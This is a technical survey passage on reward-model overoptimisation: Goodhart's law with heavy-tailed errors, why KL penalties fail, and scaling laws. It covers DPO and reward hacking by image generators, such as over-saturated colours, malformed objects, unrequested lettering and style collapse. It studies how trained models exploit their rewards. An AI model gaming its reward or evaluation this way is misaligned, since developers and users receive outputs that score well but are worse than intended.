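Suppose the proxy reward *U* of an output is its true quality *V* plus an error *X*. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao and colleagues proved that the expected quality of an output with score *u* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

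When quality and error have equal variances, each makes up half of a score on average. The best of 10 samples scores 2.18 on average, of which 1.09 is quality. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58, of which 2.29 is quality. As the number of samples *n* grows, the reward model overrates the selected output by more, but the output keeps improving.

That reassuring result depends on how often very large errors occur. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million outputs. If the errors instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, they exceed 5 about once in 620 outputs. The table gives the average score and quality of the selected output in both cases.

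| Samples | Score, normal error | Quality, normal error | Score, t-distributed error | Quality, t-distributed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.14 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.25 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.33 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 17.5 | 0.28 |

At 10 samples the two cases are almost the same. At 10,000, the t-distributed errors produce a score three times as high, but the top-scoring output is close to a random one in quality. Its high score nearly always comes from a large error in the reward model, and that error is independent of quality.

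### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. The t distribution is heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns in the table. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its starting level as selection pushes scores higher. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

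They also proved that a KL penalty cannot rule out the bad outcome when errors are heavy-tailed. With the t-distributed errors above, for example, a policy could behave exactly like the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise produce outputs whose error exceeds 1,000, which the starting model produces about twice in ten billion attempts. This would raise the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.17. A policy that instead produces errors above one million, once in 100,000 outputs, gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003. Neither policy improves quality. If the errors were normally distributed, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5,000, and any practical penalty would exclude it.

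The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing during training. A reward with an upper limit prevents this particular failure.

To see whether real reward models make heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's result on random tokens was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

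They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a stronger one might have found something worse.

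### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward can fall when a language model is optimized against a proxy, which would not happen if the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Their gold model had six billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its labels had between three million and three billion. They used each proxy either to select outputs from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters or to train that model, and tracked the gold score throughout.

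They describe the results in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from *n* alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The gold reward, measured from a starting value of zero, fits one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

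The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method (this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of *d*, and β is how fast that gain erodes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

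The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it looks like this:

| *d* | KL divergence | Samples needed | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

Going from 150 samples to the peak takes about nine times the work and adds 0.05. Losing the whole gain would take 200 billion samples, so the computation required keeps most users of best-of-n away from the worst part of the curve. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

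For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where its derivative, α − β log *d* − β, is zero. This happens at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β*d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at *d* = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20, and the gold reward there is 1.8. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the outputs and to over-optimise them. The same divergence, such as 10, therefore corresponds to different amounts of improvement or over-optimisation in the two methods. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

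Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size and β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so one can predict the peak for a size nobody has trained. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

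Policy size affected overoptimisation less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better outputs than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

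More surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not its gold reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can move erratically. One question in the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole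 above the sponge, which few people would do. The curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so they don't include errors in the gold model itself.

### Why the gold reward falls

Independent, normally distributed error makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, an effect Gao and colleagues link to α. They attribute most of the decline in gold reward, and so most of β, to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. The extra length increases the reward model's error and also makes the answer worse, so error and quality are no longer independent.

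Kwa and colleagues also think dependence explains the decline. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality, yet selection still fails. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores outputs perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, and makes large, normally distributed errors on those in between. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the middling outputs. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that reach it tends to 1, rather than to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs at the upper edge of the middle band need slightly less error to reach a given score. In either case, overrated middling outputs outscore the best ones, even though the reward model scores the best ones perfectly.

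Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how dependence can produce a rise followed by a fall even when all scores are normally distributed. They consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Let right answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of *n* normal scores is roughly the mean plus $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about $n^\star$ samples, where

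$$\sqrt{2\log n^\star} = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

provided that right answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more. Suppose right answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The fraction is then 4, so log $n^\star$ is 8 and the crossover is at about 3,000 samples, where both maxima are near 6. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 2, the crossover would be at about seven samples. A reward model can therefore be right in most pairwise comparisons and still pick mostly wrong answers from a large enough set.

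Real reward models often fit this description. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems, using reward models that rank near the top of a standard benchmark. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, though one reward model was the main exception. The analysis does not apply directly to images or essays, which have no clear line between right and wrong.

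*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It attributes the difference to the tail of the error (the gap between the measure and the goal). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the result also depends on how the error relates to the goal. In one of its examples, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

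*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that in best-of-n sampling, as *n* increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it changes direction, it can either rise and then fall, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, or fall and then rise. So a developer who sees quality drop at small *n* can't conclude from that alone that more samples would make it worse.

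### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Yang and colleagues used to train their prompt writer, has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation still occurs. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained at seven strengths of the KL constraint. The gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

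For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* did about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs produced their best summaries within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and were worse by the end of it.

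DPO has an implicit reward model, which may explain this. The method treats

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

as the reward, with β again the KL coefficient, and fits it to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. A limited set of choices leaves this reward largely undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody ever sees C. If the starting model made A and B equally likely, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 50% has exactly the same loss as one that gives each 1% and C 98%. In a small simulated task with one recorded preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods did move substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

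Policy size mattered more here than in the earlier experiments with a separate reward model, where it made little difference. The 1-billion-parameter policy over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one did so less, particularly with IPO. This may be because a larger policy in DPO is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models were harder to over-optimise in the earlier experiments too.

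Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had a visible relation to the quality of the summaries. A developer using DPO therefore cannot detect over-optimisation from the usual training statistics.

### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

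$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

They derive it from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each response suitable with probability *p*. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, but its gain Δ over μ cannot exceed

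$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives the two limits separately. The limit from *K* holds because good responses are rare under the starting policy, and a small KL divergence allows only a small shift of probability towards rare responses. A standard inequality between a distribution's mean and its KL divergence turns this into

$$\Delta \leq \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

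for every positive number *t*. The best choice is *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which makes the two terms equal and gives Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*). This limit would apply even to a policy with perfect knowledge of every reward.

*M* limits how much information about rewards the policy can use. Each comparison involves two responses, so *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* of them. The data contain no information about the rest, so any way of choosing among those gives an average reward of μ. At best, the policy can choose the highest-reward response among those that appear in the data and suit the prompt, and there are at most 2*pM* of these on average. The expected maximum of *m* normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log *m*). The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for prompts with no suitable response in the data.

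Aouad and colleagues also come close to the bound by taking about √(2*M*) responses and comparing every pair, which reveals their full ranking. Since log √*M* is half of log *M*, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when *K* and *M* are large. The same scaling holds when annotators make random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Doubling the data helps very little under this law. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) from 3.03 to 3.15, or 3.7%. Squaring the number of comparisons, from 10,000 to 100 million, doubles the logarithm and so raises its square root by 41%. Even these improvements require the KL budget to grow along with log *M*. Each doubling of the data justifies an extra 0.69 of KL divergence, which in best-of-n sampling means doubling *n*. If the budget stays fixed and is already the smaller of the two terms, more data doesn't help.

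To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons it had judged. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any *n*. The table shows how much of the variation in that peak each type of curve explained for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies.

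| Curve fitted to the peak gold reward | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 99.2% |
| log *M* | 99.0% |
| √*M* | 80.3% |
| *M* | 57.1% |

A logarithmic curve of some kind clearly fits the results better than growth with *M* or √*M*. √(log *M*) and log *M* are harder to distinguish because they are almost proportional over this range. With noisy labels, log *M* fitted the smallest proxies slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. With clean labels, √(log *M*) had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger sizes. Reweighting the sampled responses by their scores instead of using best-of-n gave similar results.

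The fits support the shape of the curve more than its constants. Sampling 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8, and log *M* exceeds 8 at about 3,000 comparisons. The short formula predicts that the gains level off there, but they continued to 300,000. A small *p* could explain this, since it reduces the number of useful comparisons per prompt, but nobody measured *p*. Each increase in data also added new prompts, so the test does not show the effect of adding comparisons on the same prompts.

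The theory also assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other. A neural network that has learned to recognise a misplaced vase in one picture can often recognise one in another, so it could in principle exceed the bound. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or collect human choices, so the theory remains to be tested on both.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to maximise

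An unhackable proxy, one that never ranks two policies the wrong way round, would avoid these problems. Skalse and colleagues show that useful proxies of this kind can exist when the choice of policies is narrow. In their cleaning robot example, the owner values three rooms equally, but suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom and leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must settle on a fixed set of rooms, this proxy never prefers a set that the owner likes less.

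The guarantee fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy reward and 1 on the owner's. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.9 on both. The attic policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the kitchen policy. Language models and image generators also have random policies, because they sample their outputs.

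Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to any set of policies that includes every small variation on some policy, not only to the set of all possible policies. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank the policies in the same order.

Suppose a policy can flip a weighted coin at the start and then act as either the best policy or the worst. Two unhackable rewards agree on which policies those are, and both rise steadily as the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 100%. Under each reward, any other policy scores the same as some mixture of the two. If that mixture has a weight of 60% under the true reward and 70% under the proxy, then a mixture with a weight of 65% is better than the policy by the true reward but worse by the proxy, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, the two weights must match for every policy, which means both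 rewards rank all policies the same way.

The theorem still applies if we discard bad policies. It covers the set of all policies within some small distance of the maximum proxy reward, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It also covers the set of all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a starting model that gives every action some probability, because this set, like the others, contains all the small variations on its members.

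For a finite list of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model, there is nearly always a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. The policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. Along a line, any non-constant reward rises steadily in one direction, so two such rewards rank the policies either identically or in exact reverse. Knowing that a safe proxy exists doesn't help anyone find it, and there is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on human choices to be safe.

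Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts reversals even when the loss of true reward is tiny or training would never reach them. A policy with a high true reward and a low proxy reward makes a pair of rewards hackable, but it does no harm, since training moves away from low proxy rewards. Their example is a robot that is learning to wash dishes but might in principle solve climate change. They suggest instead measuring how likely training is to reach policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, and how much true reward is lost when it does.

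## What image generators learn to exploit

Experiments have found several kinds of reward-model error that image generators learn to exploit during training. People can often see the resulting faults at a glance, and the type of fault depends largely on which reward model is used.

### One generator trained on four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards by training copies of the same generator on different ones. The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that produces an image as a series of tokens. One copy trained on HPSv2, another on the object detector Grounding DINO, and a third on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth trained on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together. Training ran for about 3,000 steps on the same prompts as T2I-R1,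 and the researchers tracked eight scores throughout, five of which were not used in any reward.

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid, over-saturated colours and less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the object |
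| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the object |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear fall | Colours still over-saturated |

DeQA is a network that rates an image's technical quality. The HPSv2 run was the least stable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

Both visible changes make sense given how the judges score images. HPSv2's annotators prioritised looks, so strong colour is an easy way to raise the score. Grounding DINO rewards objects it can detect. A background adds nothing to that score and may make the object harder to detect, so the reward does not favour keeping it.

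PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. PickScore, like HPSv2, predicts human preferences, so it should have risen somewhat if the HPSv2 run had made pictures that people liked more.

Hong and colleagues treat this mismatch between scores as direct evidence of reward hacking. Some of the mismatch arises because the reward is incomplete. A developer who wants beauty as well as detectable objects can add an aesthetic score, as the combined run partly did. Malformed objects are a harder problem, because they appeared under all four rewards.

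### Malformed objects

The trained generators drew physically impossible tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no reward had discouraged such pictures, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images made from the same prompt, in which people had judged one image well-formed and the other malformed. They gave each reward one point for ranking the well-formed image higher and half a point for a tie.

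| Score | Sound image higher | Tied | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

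Random guessing would usually score between 0.43 and 0.57 on a test of this size, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA, another measure of image quality, gave the malformed image the higher score more often than chance would explain.

Grounding DINO and ORM seldom scored a malformed image above a well-formed one, but they gave both the same score in about 70% of cases. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave both images 1.0, while HPSv2 gave the malformed one 0.299 and the well-formed one 0.280. If a detector recognises a bent racket as a racket, GRPO therefore reinforces the bent racket as strongly as a straight one.

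This explains why malformed objects survive training, but it does not show that training made them more common. Small generators draw malformed objects even without this training. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports faithfulness scores from the EvalAlign benchmark, which measure how well the content of an image fits reality. The one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training, and its four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.869 before training and between 0.854 and 0.896 after. Training on these rewards seems to have left the problem mostly unchanged.

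### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built the judge in the last row of the table to fill this gap. ArtifactReward shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and asks whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the share of probability that goes to "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}} + p_{\mathrm{no}}}$$

The model's weights stay fixed. Instead, an automatic search improves the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images:

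1. Start from a plain question about whether anything in the image looks unrealistic.
2. Find the labelled images that the current question gets wrong.
3. Have a language model work out what went wrong and write new versions of the question.
4. Keep the versions whose answers fit the labels best, and repeat.

The resulting question is about irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors. It includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, so that the model does not count a requested melting clock as a fault.

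The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the images used to tune the question. Training a generator on ArtifactReward alongside another reward is a more useful test.

### Better than the untrained model, with visible faults

That test used WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, calls for mooncakes. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, rates each image for consistency with the request (70% of the total), realism (20%) and aesthetic quality (10%). The table gives totals for both sizes of Janus-Pro, with and without ArtifactReward (AR) added to the reward. T2I-R1's own reward combines HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

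| Reward | 1B | 1B with AR | 7B | 7B with AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1's combination | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

At one billion parameters, every model with the faults described above, such as garish colours or missing backgrounds, still beat the untrained model overall on WISE. None of these runs therefore counts as reward hacking on that benchmark under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the policy to end up worse than it started. A developer who compared only the total scores before and after training would have approved all of these models.

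Training on HPSv2 did lower the total for the seven-billion-parameter model. The aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. If GPT-4o's ratings are sound, this meets even the stricter definition. Training the same model on Grounding DINO left the total unchanged. A plausible explanation is that the small model was weak enough for even a crude reward to improve its pictures, whereas the larger model had less room to improve and more quality to lose. Two model sizes, with one figure for each setting, are not enough to confirm this.

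Adding ArtifactReward raised the total score in all ten comparisons, mainly by improving realism. With HPSv2 on the smaller model, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. In the same setting, the EvalAlign faithfulness score rose from 0.757 to 0.930, a far larger change than any of the original rewards had produced.

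All these ratings come from other models, and Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators. The results also don't show whether a generator would eventually exploit ArtifactReward, which misranked about one pair in five before any generator had trained against it.

### Emptied scenes and enlarged lettering

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models trained on GenEval's pass-or-fail checks for particular objects can produce missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures very early in training. The paper describes these problems as typically more severe than the recurring styles and colours that preference scores produce. Adding a human preference score to the GenEval reward kept the required objects and made the scenes richer.

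*GDRO* (2026) shows similar results for Flow-GRPO. With GenEval as the reward, Flow-GRPO's images mostly became flat drawings on plain backgrounds, with objects out of proportion. When the reward came from a program that reads text in images, the generator made the requested lettering larger, bolder and straighter. The words became easier to read but crowded out other things described in the prompt.

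This exploit works even when the text-reading program reads the words correctly, as it usually does, because the reward covers only the text part of the request. If a user asks for a café at dusk with a small sign that says "Open", a picture filled by the word "OPEN" can earn the full reward without showing a café.

*GDRO* also compares its own training method with Flow-GRPO at the same reward level. Images from its method kept the details that Flow-GRPO's images had lost. The comparison relies on selected examples, but it suggests that a generator can reach that score without removing details from the scene.

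*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found a milder version of the problem. Flow-GRPO and a method meant to resist reward hacking both raised Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy at writing requested text from 0.58 to 0.91. Even with that method, the text reward slightly harmed aesthetics, and training on PickScore tended to reduce image quality.

### Writing the answer into the picture

In one of the oldest examples, an image generator added lettering that nobody requested. Black and colleagues wanted to train Stable Diffusion to follow prompts without collecting human labels. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and a program measured how close the description was in meaning to the prompt. They used that similarity as the reward.

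For prompts that specified a number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling that number to the image. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA's description reflected the writing, so the image earned a high reward despite showing the wrong number of turtles.

Researchers call this a typographic attack. Written words in an image can override what it shows, because models such as CLIP learned to associate both with the same captions. A person designing an attack would spell the word correctly, so the garbled spelling here suggests that training gradually reinforced any marks that moved LLaVA's description towards the prompt.

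A detector such as GenEval's counts boxes around turtles and does not process text, so this trick would not raise its count. Black and colleagues do not report how often the lettering appeared, and they left over-optimisation to later work. For their main results, they manually inspected the saved versions of each model and chose the last one before its images began to deteriorate.

They also saw over-optimisation in a run that used ImageReward. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic predictor's score, which was not part of the reward, dropped within 25,000 scored images. They describe the decline as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

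### People and cartoons nobody asked for

A prompt leaves much of the image unspecified, and a generator can fill in whatever the reward model scores highly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples of this with a new type of reward model, DiNa-LRM. Diffusion models usually work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. DiNa-LRM scores this latent directly, which saves the computation needed to turn it into pixels. It learned from about 800,000 of the comparisons used for HPSv3.

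The researchers used DiNa-LRM to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster version of Flow-GRPO, and held PickScore back as a stand-in for the gold reward. At first both scores rose together. Later PickScore stalled or fell, while DiNa-LRM's score levelled off or fluctuated widely. By step 780, two habits had appeared:

- The generator sometimes added human figures to scenes whose prompts did not mention anyone.
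- It drifted strongly towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for a realistic picture.

Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the added human figures to the reward model, which tended to score images with people higher. They give no specific cause for the drift towards anime, and they show examples of both changes without counting them. A KL penalty and tighter clipping delayed the problem.

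Neither tendency contradicts the prompt. A castle drawn in anime style or with a woman at the gate is still a castle, so a judge that only checks for the requested things is unlikely to mark either picture down. RePrompt's over-specified prompts passed its image judges in much the same way.

Other rewards have produced a similar drift in style. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on the aesthetic predictor, its pictures of animals changed from photographs to artistic drawings. The predictor had learned from 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artwork, so the change reflected a real pattern in the ratings. When the reward was based on LLaVA's descriptions of the images, nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may contain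 more cartoons than photographs of scenes like a dolphin riding a bike, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily.

### Collapse onto one style

A preference score rates one image at a time, so it can't measure whether a thousand images share the same face. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss of variety "preference mode collapse" and introduces a benchmark to measure it. The paper on Pref-GRPO, another training method, also reports a collapse under HPSv2.

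The DivGenBench benchmark has 3,200 prompts that make specific requests. They are split evenly into four groups, which vary the person's identity, the artistic style, the layout and the photographic tone respectively. The benchmark measures how alike the faces are, how many styles the generator covers, how widely it spreads objects around the frame, and how much the tone varies. It therefore tests whether different requests lead to different pictures, but not how much the images for a single prompt vary.

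Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods. One row below adds CLIPScore to the reward, and another shows D²-Align, their proposed remedy. A lower face score means more varied faces. Higher is better in every other column.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Faces | Styles | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untrained | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
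| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIPScore added | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPSv2.1 score but lost three quarters of FLUX's style coverage. The generators trained with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. They also did not follow prompts for black-and-white or dimly lit pictures and failed to draw well-known characters such as Iron Man.

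Under Flow-GRPO, GenEval fell sharply, from 0.663 to 0.517, and the aesthetic predictor's score also fell. Checking another preference score would not have revealed the damage, because ImageReward rose slightly, from 1.670 to 1.703, and PickScore hardly changed.

D²-Align starts from an observation about the judge. HPSv2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images, even when the prompt asks for a minimalist style. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowers its score, which brings the score closer to what a person would give. Chen and colleagues wanted a correction that did not depend on choosing such words by hand. HPSv2.1 compares an image embedding with a text embedding *e*, so they learn a vector *b* that shifts the text embedding:

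$$e_{\pm} = \mathrm{normalise}(e \pm b), \qquad \tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

The corrected reward compares the image with $\tilde{e}$ instead of *e*. With ω at 1.5, the value they chose, and ignoring the rescaling to unit length, $\tilde{e}$ is simply *e* + 2*b*. Training has two stages:

1. Keep the generator frozen and adjust *b* so that the generator's existing images get high corrected scores.
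2. Freeze *b* and train the generator on the corrected reward.

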